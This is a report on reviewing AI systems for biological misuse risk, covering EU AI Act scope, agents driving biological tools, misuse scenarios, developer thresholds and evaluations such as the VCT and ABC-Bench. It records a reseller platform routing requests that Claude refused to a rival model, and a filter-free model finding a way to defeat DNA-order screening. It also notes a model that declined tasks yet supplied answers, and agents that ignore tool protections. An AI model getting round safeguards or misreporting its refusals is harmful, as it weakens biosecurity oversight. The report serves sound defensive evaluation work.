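It is unclear whether the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to some biological AI tools. Since August 2025, the Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Only general-purpose models can be subject to the stricter duties. Under guidelines from the EU's AI Office, a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate either language (as text or audio) or images or video from text.

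The largest version of ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the limit, but it may fall outside the rules because it generates proteins. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, argues that the AI Office could bring it within the rules in either of two ways. It could accept protein sequences as a language, since the guidelines do not specify human language. Or it could apply an exception for models that fail the usual test but show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently. Hopkins considers ESM3 general enough because it works across the sequence, structure and function of proteins.

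The language argument is the weaker of the two. "Text or audio" suggests human language, and Hopkins acknowledges that the guidelines appear to exclude such models. The generality argument depends on whether breadth within one science is enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports a broad view by counting AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 as general-purpose, but it is a scientific report and does not interpret the Act. A similar ambiguity affected Manlangit and colleagues' count of protein-engineering models, which left out ESM-3 because the database they used classed it as "general purpose".

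Even if ESM3 counts as general-purpose, the stricter duties would not apply automatically. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, so regulators would have to designate a smaller model individually. Hopkins wants biology-specific guidance so that developers do not have to wait for case-by-case decisions. She responds to critics who fear this would hamper research by arguing that the strictest rules would apply only to the most powerful models and that the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

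A company's own screening should not depend on how this dispute ends, because a model's abilities are the same under either classification. EvolutionaryScale took precautions with ESM3 by offering the model through an interface on its own servers and openly releasing only a smaller version. Rivera reports that the company also removed potentially concerning proteins from the smaller version's training data.

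### Agents that use biological AI tools

A customer may use a model like ESM3 only through an agent that runs it and passes the results to other software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, argues in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) that such combinations may have abilities that evaluators miss when they test each part alone. Biological AI tools usually require expertise in both biology and computing, because the user has to choose the right tool, prepare the data, write scripts, interpret technical results and feed them into the next program. An agent can take over many of these steps even if it contributes no new biological knowledge.

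In a harmless project, a chemist who cannot program could ask an AI agent in plain English to develop an enzyme that breaks down plastic. The agent would choose a protein-design model, run it, rank the results with a second model and prepare a DNA order. A reviewer who looked at each part separately might see a language model with limited design ability, two tools that few people can operate and an ordinary order form. Connected, these parts would let the chemist do work that previously required a specialist.

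Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, that language-model agents could perform initial interactions with biological AI tools, which could reduce the expertise users need. They recommended further testing of the agents' design abilities, so the study is weak evidence that an agent could produce a working biological design.

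Much of the Frontier Model Forum's brief concerns what agents may be able to do, and it relies partly on conversations with experts. Its advice about safeguards is better supported because it cites recent experiments. The Forum warns that protections built into individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may not respect them. A company therefore cannot assume that a tool is safe for an agent to use just because its supplier has restricted it.

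Reviewing the combination is harder than reviewing each part. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) left the integration of language models with biological tools out of its risk evaluation because there were no standard benchmarks. An agent with ten tools can also pass one tool's output to another in 90 ways, not counting longer chains, so reviewers have to choose the workflows that customers are most likely to use and those that seem most open to misuse. They also need records of whole tasks, since a suspicious pattern may appear only across several steps.

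The brief concentrates on tools that help to design, modify or optimise something biological, and largely sets aside those used for benign classification or quality control. It recommends that developers and deployers consider, at a minimum, the maturity of the biological tool and the behaviour of the agent that operates it.

### Building on another company's model

Most companies that deploy AI build on another developer's model. That developer can test the model without its filters and knows the most about how it was made, while the deploying company knows what it has added and who its customers are. Neither can properly review the finished product without information from the other.

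The downstream firm can usually rely on a credible developer's findings about the model's biological knowledge and general abilities. It can also rely on filters that run on the developer's servers, if they apply to its account. Repeating the developer's tests would be expensive and probably produce poorer evidence. But those findings apply only to the version and settings the developer tested. The firm should ask whether the system card describes the version it has licensed, whether the tests included tools, and how much notice it will get of changes. If the developer redirects biology requests to an older model, as Anthropic does with Fable, the firm also needs to know which model will answer its customers.

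The firm must consider its users and check its own additions, including further training, private data, connected equipment and any filters it has relaxed. The firm and the model's developer can easily leave monitoring to each other. The developer may see a million requests from one business account, while the firm knows that they came from a thousand customers. One customer's suspicious requests may be almost impossible to detect unless the firm shares user identifiers with the developer or does the monitoring itself.

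A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has more to do, because it must install any filters itself and the original developer cannot monitor how people use the model. If the developer never published a biological assessment, the firm must carry out or commission one.

### Four hard cases

The triggers give different results for four common kinds of product.

| Trigger | Customer-service chatbot | Start-up's protein-design model | Laboratory assistant | Minor update |
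|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Yes, from the licensed model | No | Yes, from the licensed model | If abilities have grown since the last review |
| Sensitive biological data | None added | Depends on the training set | Possibly, from customers | If the developer added some |
| Designs sequences or predicts pathogen properties | No specialised tools | Yes | Yes, through its tools | If this ability is new or better |
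| Laboratory equipment or ordering | No | No | Yes | If there is a new connection |
| Users | Public | Researchers, or anyone if published | Laboratory staff | If access has widened |
| Open weights | No | If the start-up publishes them | No | If the developer now publishes them |
| Result | Screening only | Full review, scaled to the tool | Full review of the combined system | Screening, then a full review if an answer has changed |

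A retailer's customer-service chatbot sets off the general-capability trigger because it runs on a frontier model that can discuss virology. A full review would achieve little if the developer has reviewed that model, its filters are still on and the retailer has added only order records and a returns policy. Anyone looking for help with biology could get at least as much from the developer's own chatbot, so the retailer's version adds almost no uplift. The retailer should record these facts instead of doing a full review. If it later moves to an open-weight model without filters, it should repeat the screening.

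A start-up's protein-design model is easier to overlook, because a small team can train one with modest computing power. The model's ability to design sequences is enough to require a full review, but the review need not be expensive. Smith, Rose and colleagues recommend assessing such tools by reading published literature and consulting experts, as an alternative to testing them directly, in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*. For a model that only makes small changes to industrial enzymes, a few days of an outside specialist's time may be enough. A model that can design almost any protein needs closer attention, particularly if the start-up wants to publish the weights.

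The start-up's response to the findings is more contentious. Carter and Butchello favour giving users access through a hosted interface, because the developer can then monitor use and apply less stringent checks to each user. A few months earlier, Rivera had argued that most academic groups could not afford to run a hosted service, and that nobody had clearly shown that the tools of the time justified one. A start-up selling access to its model would need to host it anyway, so the objection about cost applies mainly to universities. The cost of hosting does not justify skipping the review, for start-ups or universities.

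The laboratory assistant is the clearest candidate for a full review because it combines a capable general-purpose model with biological AI tools and can send instructions to equipment or place orders. Selling only to established laboratories reduces the risk from malicious strangers, but an employee could still misuse the assistant, and a faulty instruction could cause an accident. The developer's system card will cover only part of the product, so the firm has to review the assistant with its tools connected. The firm could release the literature-search function earlier if that function works separately and passes the screening, and keep ordering switched off until it completes the full review.

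The team should repeat the screening for every update, whatever its version number, because version 4.1 might connect a model to a DNA supplier while version 5.0 might only change the screen layout. It should order a full review if any answer has changed in a way that could increase the risk. If a company requires a new review only when an update raises a biology test score by at least five points, four updates of four points each would raise the score by 16 without triggering a review. The company should therefore compare each update with the last version that had a full review. A downstream firm should do the same when its supplier changes the underlying model, even if the firm has not changed its own code.

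## Misuse scenarios and thresholds of concern

A full review often begins with a worry such as "terrorists might use this", which is too vague to investigate. Reviewers can make it testable by writing misuse scenarios that specify the actor, the stage of a harmful effort the system might help with, and what the actor could do without the system. The company can then test these scenarios and compare the results with the capability thresholds in its safety framework.

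### From a worry to a scenario

A usable misuse scenario specifies who the user is, what resources they have and what help they need. For an AI laboratory assistant that combines a general-purpose model with biological AI tools, "someone could make a weapon with it" is too broad, because it covers both a curious teenager and a government laboratory. A narrower scenario is a biology graduate working alone, with a year to spare and modest savings, who asks the assistant why an experiment keeps failing and could not have found the answer with a search engine and textbooks. Reviewers can test that scenario with harmless experiments of similar difficulty. They would need a separate scenario for a customer's employee, who already has a laboratory and would mainly gain speed.

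Scenarios can describe the stages of misuse in general terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists developing ideas, acquiring materials and equipment, designing a weapon and solving technical problems, and releasing the weapon. It also includes the ability to carry out biological research autonomously, which could help at several stages. More detail than this would make the scenarios themselves sensitive.

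The actor in a misuse scenario needs careful description. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers. Some policies used labels such as "low skilled" and "well-resourced" without defining them, and several, including Cohere's and Nvidia's, described no actor for biological weapons. One of the fullest descriptions, from the AI company Magic, is for cyberattacks and specifies a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing.

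Zhang proposes that developers describe each actor by six attributes before testing begins: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These choices affect how the test should be run. If a model gives a useful answer once in a hundred attempts, testers who ask five times have about a 5% chance of seeing it, while those who ask a hundred times have about a 63% chance. A patient, well-funded group is more like the testers who ask a hundred times, provided it can recognise the right answer. The six attributes don't include motive, so reviewers have to make a separate assumption about it.

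The Frontier Model Forum warns in its July 2026 brief on agents that sophisticated groups, including states, may also value agents that make their work harder to detect or trace. A review that measures only biological knowledge would miss this risk. The Forum also considers agents that carry out parts of a harmful project with little human involvement. A bioengineering researcher writing in War on the Rocks thinks an agent could not yet order supplies and receive a finished virus almost unnoticed, because the laboratory work still takes trained hands. Most companies can give such scenarios low priority for now, but a company that connects agents to laboratory robots should write one.

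### Choosing the baseline

The measured uplift depends on the comparison as much as on the system. For a given actor and task,

uplift = P(success with the system) − P(success with the baseline).

Suppose novices complete a harmless test task 10% of the time with textbooks, 15% with internet search, 30% with an open-weight model that anyone can already download, and 35% with a new chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is 25 percentage points over textbooks, 20 over search and 5 over the open-weight model. A company that adds safeguards when uplift reaches 10 points would add them if it compared the chatbot with textbooks or search, but not if it compared it with the open-weight model.

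This is already a practical problem. Zhang reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Leading Chinese open-weight models performed comparably. Anyone who used the open-weight models as the baseline would have concluded that the closed model added very little on that test.

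Developers have chosen different baselines. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT. Anthropic's 2025 wording used online resources from 2023, while Amazon used whatever research and tools were publicly available at the time. The Frontier Model Forum sees problems with both fixed and moving baselines. If the baseline rises every year, each new model may seem to add little even as the absolute danger grows. A fixed baseline avoids this but may become too rigid as the world changes. By 2030, almost any chatbot might exceed a 2021 baseline, even if it added nothing to what people already had.

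Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months to a year, so including them in the baseline makes it rise especially fast. Including them also lets every developer excuse its own release by pointing to someone else's. A company can report two figures, one against a fixed baseline to show how much the danger has grown and one against a current baseline to show what this release would add. If the first figure is large and the second small, restricting one product may achieve little, and governments or DNA suppliers may have to respond instead.

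### Why pandemics come first

Reviewers could write hundreds of scenarios, so they need a way to choose among them. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) argues for concentrating on work that could cause a human pandemic, a comparable outbreak among animals or plants, or other widespread environmental harm. Such harms may be almost impossible to stop once they begin. The paper also argues that testing a model for every possible accident or crime involving biology is infeasible, and that attempting it would hold back too much research and preparation for disease.

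A simple calculation supports this priority. Suppose one scenario has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people, and another has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing an attack that kills 50. The expected deaths are 10 and 0.5, so the pandemic deserves more attention even though it is ten thousand times less likely. However, the order would reverse if the pandemic were more than 20 times less likely than assumed, and nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of 20.

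Pannu and colleagues also want evaluators to test for capabilities instead of working from a list of pathogens. A list gives a clear rule and remains useful for controlling access to physical samples. But researchers can now combine parts of different organisms, and an AI system might help create an agent that no list includes. Evaluators would therefore test, for example, whether a system could help make a biological agent spread more easily, regardless of which agent it is. They would consider that ability alongside improvements in other technologies, because a modest advance in design might matter much more once laboratory work becomes easier.

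This focus may lead reviewers to neglect smaller harms. A toxin does not spread from person to person, so an attack with one would rarely reach pandemic scale, though it could still kill many people. Pannu and colleagues include some toxin design in their list of worrying capabilities, but their main test gives it little weight. A company can reasonably spend most of its effort on pandemics, but some products may need a different focus. If a start-up's model designs only toxins or venom-like proteins, a review limited to pandemics would miss its most obvious risk.

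### The thresholds side by side

When Pannu and colleagues surveyed twelve leading developers in March 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published specific biological thresholds. By May 2025 Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had also published theirs, and the Frontier Model Forum found that all six firms asked, in slightly different words, whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat.

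The following table compares that shared test with three developers' thresholds. The CB-1 definition comes from *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The CB-2 definition is a paraphrase from *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind definitions come from the Forum's 2025 collection. In April 2026, Zhang still listed the same version of OpenAI's framework but found that Google DeepMind had moved to a new version in September 2025. That version refers to "low to medium resourced actors".

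| Threshold | Actor | What the model could do | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 (2026) | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain, and use, weapons capable of catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic CB-2 (May 2026) | Anyone developing a novel weapon | Take the place of world-leading specialists from start to finish | The specialists' own expertise |
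| OpenAI High (April 2025) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical (April 2025) | An expert, or a model acting without human intervention | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle itself using connected equipment | None |
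| Google DeepMind critical capability level (as of May 2025) | A "low-resourced actor" | Significantly assist with dual-use protocols, substantially increasing the ability to cause mass casualties | None |
| Frontier Model Forum (May 2025) | People with limited scientific expertise | Significantly enable them to obtain, produce or use biological threats | Other available resources |

The definitions are most similar for novices. Above that level, OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that helps an expert, while Anthropic's CB-2 covers a model that could replace one. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's Critical threshold without reaching CB-2.

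All the novice thresholds depend on a word such as "significant" or "meaningful", which the Forum acknowledges developers must interpret for themselves. Anthropic's 2025 definition was unusually specific about the actor, who had funding, up to a year and no specialist expertise at the start. A company writing its own threshold would benefit from including that level of detail and stating how large an improvement it would consider significant.

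### When tests cannot rule a threshold out

Anthropic based its original policy of September 2023 on "if-then" commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. This works when tests give a clear result, but by 2025 they often did not. Models answered difficult biology questions well, but developers could not tell whether that would let a novice make a weapon.

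Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic and OpenAI added precautions that year, Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 in May. In effect, a developer now needed evidence of safety to leave safeguards off, rather than evidence of danger to add them, as the original rule required. A missing safeguard could contribute to a catastrophe, which is worse than inconveniencing legitimate users with an unneeded one.

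The uncertainty then shifted from whether models could help novices to whether they could help experts. Anthropic was confident that its 2025 models were far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". That spring it concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because the model could save even experts substantial time.

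On 26 May 2026 Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 "to better track the threat model of concern". The earlier definition covered help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one covers the ability to replace world-leading specialists throughout a project. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic considers this a clarification, not a change of substance. Two weeks later, in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, although it found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors.

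That finding would have been harder to reconcile with the earlier definition. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since almost any capable research assistant gives an expert team some help. It also introduced protections against both kinds of risk despite its verdict on CB-2, so there is no sign that the new wording weakened its safeguards. Still, outsiders will struggle to trust a threshold that a company redefines just as its models approach it. Microsoft's rule against relaxing the severity threshold for software flaws exists to prevent that doubt. A company that needs to reword a threshold should at least publish its verdict under both versions.

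Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. In September the company wrote that it restricted biology questions on Fable 5 because the evidence on its current models was "no longer certain".

### Scientists in Anthropic's disclosure

That statement appeared in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes abuse of the company's models between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support developing biological weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had previously published such evidence from its own platform. The cases matter for choosing the actor in a misuse scenario because Anthropic had aimed its 2025 safeguards mainly at novices trying to recreate known weapons, but everyone in these cases was a working scientist.

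In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better able to evade immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

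Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how a bird virus adapts to mammals. The filters restricted this person to weaker models, and Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The remaining two cases involved toxins and venom-derived molecules, which a review limited to pandemics might not have covered.

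Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. All the work had possible medical uses, and even the researchers may not have known its ultimate purpose. The company cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of staff believed they were doing basic or defensive research. So asking users about their intentions may not help, even when they answer honestly. Anthropic also argues that an openly malicious request usually suggests an unsophisticated actor, because a capable one would make the work look like ordinary science.

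These cases are weak evidence about how often experts misuse AI. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and novel, and says they are not typical. Deidre McPhillips reported for CNN that the company found about 35 "distinct research efforts" with potentially concerning activity over 30 days, but nobody can turn that into a rate without knowing how many biologists use Claude. Hiding one's location is also ambiguous, because scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve have to do it to use Claude even for harmless work.

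The cases also show why the baseline matters for experts. A specialist could have written the grant application without Claude, so the main gain was time. The developer of the reseller platform arranged for another company's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. A refusal from Claude may therefore have changed little for the platform's users, and the relevant comparison was with a rival chatbot rather than a search engine.

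Novices remain a concern because they are numerous and have the most to learn, but the disclosure makes it hard to defend a review that considers only them. The researcher in War on the Rocks goes further, arguing that AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, mainly through specialised biological tools and not chatbots. The researcher illustrates this with the harmless task of designing proteins that bind to a target. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025. A team that tested ten designs would have had about a 1% chance of at least one success in 2022, and better than 99% in 2025. A small group with ordinary laboratory training may now be able to do work that once needed a large organisation.

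### Would intermediate levels help?

People with that kind of training fall between Anthropic's two thresholds. They know too much to count as novices under CB-1, and a model could help them considerably without meeting CB-2, which requires it to replace the world's leading specialists. Two thresholds may therefore be too coarse for the decisions developers now face.

The coarseness also means that reviewers can conclude that a model has not crossed CB-2 by identifying just one step where its ability is missing or uncertain. To conclude that it has, they would need evidence that it could support a whole project, which no ethical test can provide. Suppose a project has five difficult steps and reviewers are 80% confident that the model can handle each one. If the steps are independent, the chance that it can handle all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The model is then more likely not to have crossed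 the threshold, but a one-in-three chance that it has crossed the most serious one is not reassuring. The true chance may be higher, because a model that handles one step well is probably better at the others too.

One proposal is to keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would address a particular bottleneck and be based on something the developer can measure, such as how much time the model saves a trained person on a task or how often an expert has to correct it. The developer would decide in advance which results trigger which precautions. Partial evidence would then lead to action, and managers would have to justify doing nothing.

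Pannu and colleagues report that in 2024 Anthropic had to consult experts if people below expert level answered advanced weapons-related questions more than 25% more accurately with its model than with Google alone. Anthropic could measure this directly, but the test covered only knowledge. Microsoft's 2025 framework had Medium, High and Critical levels, and Medium covered some help for an expert working on a known threat. The levels still described developing a weapon, so adding a third one did not make the evidence easier to obtain.

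The main objection to warning levels is that the cut-offs would be arbitrary, because nobody knows how much more dangerous the world becomes when a trained biologist finishes a task in half the time. Low cut-offs would also cause constant alarms and restrict useful research, and a company could revise inconvenient levels just as it can revise a red line. These problems are manageable if the first warning triggers an inexpensive step, such as a review by outside biologists or closer monitoring, and the company restricts users only on stronger evidence. A company with one modest product needs just a single warning level below its main threshold and a named person who must respond to it. That would give the company time to act before the evidence became alarming.

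## Testing what the system can do

A warning level is only useful if the company can tell when its system has reached it. Question sets take the least effort, because a computer can ask the questions and mark the answers. Tasks for AI agents take more effort, because someone has to build a working environment with software tools. Open-ended probing takes the most specialist time and is the hardest to repeat.

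The Frontier Model Forum classifies tests by method and by subject. The methods are benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), red-team exercises (in which people attack the model and adapt to its answers), and controlled studies of how much a model helps people. The subjects are scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the ability to automate steps of the work. A company can use this classification to find gaps in its testing. For example, a firm that has tested its laboratory assistant's knowledge with ten question sets has still learned almost nothing about what happens when the assistant controls equipment. The classification covers language models, so biological AI tools need separate tests.

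### Question sets

According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, question sets made up around 40% of the biological tests in Anthropic's model cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. Question sets are the only tests that outsiders can easily compare across companies and over time.

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory troubleshooting. SecureBio describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions anonymously, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image. SecureBio excluded general laboratory methods and some material it judged too hazardous.

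In the format that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes, each question has four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Someone who judged each of six statements correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get only about 26% (0.8⁶) of such questions right. The virologists, who averaged 22.1%, could therefore still have judged most of the individual statements correctly.

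| Who answered | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Virologists, on questions in their own areas | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, before release (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | About 54% |

All these figures come from SecureBio. OpenAI got 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its own run, which used 350 of SecureBio's questions instead of 322. Meta tested its Code World Model on only the 101 questions without images, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* puts the result roughly level with human experts. Before comparing its model with others, a company has to check that they were all tested on the same questions.

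A high score shows that a model can give good troubleshooting advice when someone describes the problem clearly. It does not show that the model is twice as good a virologist as the experts. SecureBio notes that each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and that individual experts were surprisingly poor at finding that consensus, while models trained on the whole field's writing were good at it. The score also does not show whether a novice would know what to ask. SecureBio replies that textbooks and the same chatbots can help a novice get far enough to have such questions. That is plausible, but the test provides no evidence for it. In *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), two of SecureBio's leaders call the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question.

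A model can score low because it lacks the knowledge or because it declined to answer. On a 60-question OpenAI test of practical know-how, GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% when they counted as right. This implies it refused about 19% of the questions and answered about 80% of the rest correctly. OpenAI's threshold on this test is 80%, so the same run falls well short of it if refusals count as wrong, roughly meets it if they are excluded, and exceeds it if they count as right. A review should report the refusal rate with every score.

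Models can also score well because the questions, or the documents behind them, were in their training data. According to its testing principles, SecureBio keeps some questions entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them. OpenAI built one of its tests from laboratory procedures that scientists had used but that were not available online. A company that writes its own questions should keep them off the internet and out of its training data.

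### Tasks performed by agents

Agent tasks measure whether a system can do a piece of work, rather than only answer questions about it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three tasks on a computer: designing DNA fragments that join into a longer piece, writing instructions for a robot that handles small volumes of liquid, and a dual-use task involving the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The agents had tools such as a programming environment and, for some tasks, web search. Software checked their work against fixed criteria, such as whether the robot would move the right volumes.

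For comparison, the researchers paid biologists to attempt the same tasks without AI, with up to five hours per task. The biologists had a doctorate or equivalent experience, and at least two years of programming. They averaged 33% on fragment design and 20% on the robot task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94% and 100%. Every model that attempted a task beat the median biologist, including two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5.

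That lead probably reflects programming skill as much as biological skill. All three tasks required code, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally design DNA fragments by hand or with dedicated software. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* concludes that models did best on well-documented tasks built around code, and performed closer to the experts' level on work that needed biological creativity. The scoring also gives partial credit, so an agent that meets nine of ten criteria scores 90%, but if the one it misses is the temperature of a reaction, the experiment may fail every time. Reviewers should therefore ask how many attempts met every criterion.

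A low score on a test that gives the model one attempt and no feedback can understate what a persistent user would achieve. In the laboratory check on the robot task, a person ran scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and gave the model the exact error message whenever a script failed to load. The model usually fixed the mistake in one step, and all three experiments worked. The success rate was higher than in the simulated version, where the model did not always check its own work.

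### Probing by experts

In open-ended probing, specialists hold long conversations with the system, follow up on its answers and look for help that fixed questions would not reveal. They usually give a written judgement instead of a score. One clearly dangerous answer shows that the system can produce one. Finding none is weaker evidence that it cannot, because the specialists may have lacked time, expertise in the right field or the persistence of a real attacker.

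Expert judgements are easier to compare if everyone rates the same answers. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) ran 1,010 open-ended questions through a model and asked 15 specialists to rate the answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public and the chance that a user would accept them. Some were microbiologists, and others knew about weapons or the covert operations of terrorists and states. This range matters because an attack also involves problems that biologists don't study, such as avoiding attention.

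The method takes a lot of specialists' time. Each specialist received 200 to 400 answers, which would take 17 to 33 hours to rate at five minutes each. Ackerman and colleagues also criticise existing benchmarks for measuring whether answers are right, not whether they add anything to traditional sources. They also object to replacing dangerous organisms with harmless ones, because the information available about them may be quite different. Their own questions name real pathogens but have no answer key, which makes the set less useful to an attacker. Most companies should still use harmless substitutes and leave anything more sensitive to a specialist organisation.

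### The assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio used all three approaches when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. From 2 to 9 April 2026, its staff had access to two checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in development. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology requests, but the model could still refuse them because OpenAI had trained it to.

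SecureBio ran four question sets on the later checkpoint and afterwards assessed GPT-5.6 Sol. The table compares the checkpoint's results with the strongest SecureBio results for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's system card.

| Question set | What it covers | GPT-5.5, before release | GPT-5.6 Sol, strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 52.0% | 53.5% |
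| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | 56.2% | 60.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work on high-concern pathogens | 64.7% | 68.4% |
| World Class Bio | Rare knowledge held by a few specialists | 53.2% | 68.3% |

GPT-5.5 outscored essentially every human expert on all four sets, although each expert usually answered only some of the questions. It refused almost no questions on the first three sets and about 5% on the last, so refusals barely affected these scores. The version tested matters too. On World Class Bio, OpenAI's later system card reports a score of 59.7% for GPT-5.5, more than six points above the April checkpoint. The model, its settings or both may have changed between the two tests.

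The results on agent tasks were less clear. On ABC-Bench, the model matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.4, on every task but set no records, and it sometimes lost marks through trivial programming errors. SecureBio also used ABLE, a set of nine tasks that follow a dual-use protein design project from planning to choosing the best candidates. The model refused so many of these that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. It also declined some tasks and then supplied much of the answer anyway. Counting those replies as refusals would have made the model seem more cautious and less capable than it was.

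Three biologists with doctorates and 36 years of laboratory experience between them then spent about 22 hours talking to the two checkpoints. When one of them described a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study that scientists had since carried out. It also misread a published paper and kept defending the mistake until the biologist pointed it out. On risky topics, it tended to discuss concepts but withhold practical details. SecureBio thought this would probably limit how much the model could help novices, but that it might still help experienced people choose research directions and use design tools. SecureBio concluded that help with sophisticated planning by experts remained a critical concern.

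That conclusion relies more on the conversations than on the scores. None of the four question sets measures how well a model plans a research project, and the model refused the agent tasks that come closest to measuring it. The biologists' judgement is useful evidence, but it comes from three people who averaged about seven hours each with a model that often declined to discuss their specialities.

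### Testing without safeguards and with realistic tools

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a later assessment that partly solved the problem of refusals. OpenAI supplied both the version it planned to launch and a "railfree" version with no filters and no trained tendency to refuse. On the DNA-screening task, the launch version refused outright, while the railfree version set a new record by reliably identifying a known method that would defeat one commercial check but would be inconvenient in practice. Testing only the launch version would not have shown what the model could do on this task.

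Companies need to know what a system can do without safeguards because safeguards can fail. Someone may find a way past them, remove them if the model's weights are open, or steal the model. Testing a version without safeguards shows how much harm a failure could allow, and so how strong the safeguards need to be. SecureBio asks developers for this version and for one as close as possible to the finished product, with the same tools and settings.

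Access to tools can change test results considerably. ABLE lets an agent search the web, write code and run protein-design software, so it reflects what a customer could do with an AI laboratory assistant much better than a chat-only test would. A firm testing its own assistant should give testers the same tools as customers and let them retry after errors, but it should simulate physical equipment and orders until it knows how the agent behaves.

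Most firms that license a model will never receive a version without safeguards. They can ask the developer whether anyone has tested one and what the results were. They can also test the product on a harmless task with and without the tools they have added. If the tools raise the success rate from 20% to 60%, the developer's results no longer apply to the product, and the firm should commission an outside assessment before release.

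### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

As with Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, a firm may be able to rule out a danger by showing that the system lacks a single ability, but confirming the danger takes evidence that the system would make a real difference to a harmful project. A high test score removes one reason for thinking the system safe without proving that it is dangerous.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three ways to show that risk is low. The first is to show that a new model is weaker than one that experts have already judged safe. If that fails, the company can look for a bottleneck, such as practical laboratory skill, that the model does not remove. If no bottleneck remains, it can simulate a large part of a harmful project with harmless materials, usually comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Each step takes more resources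 than the last, so a company with a modest model may be able to stop after the first.

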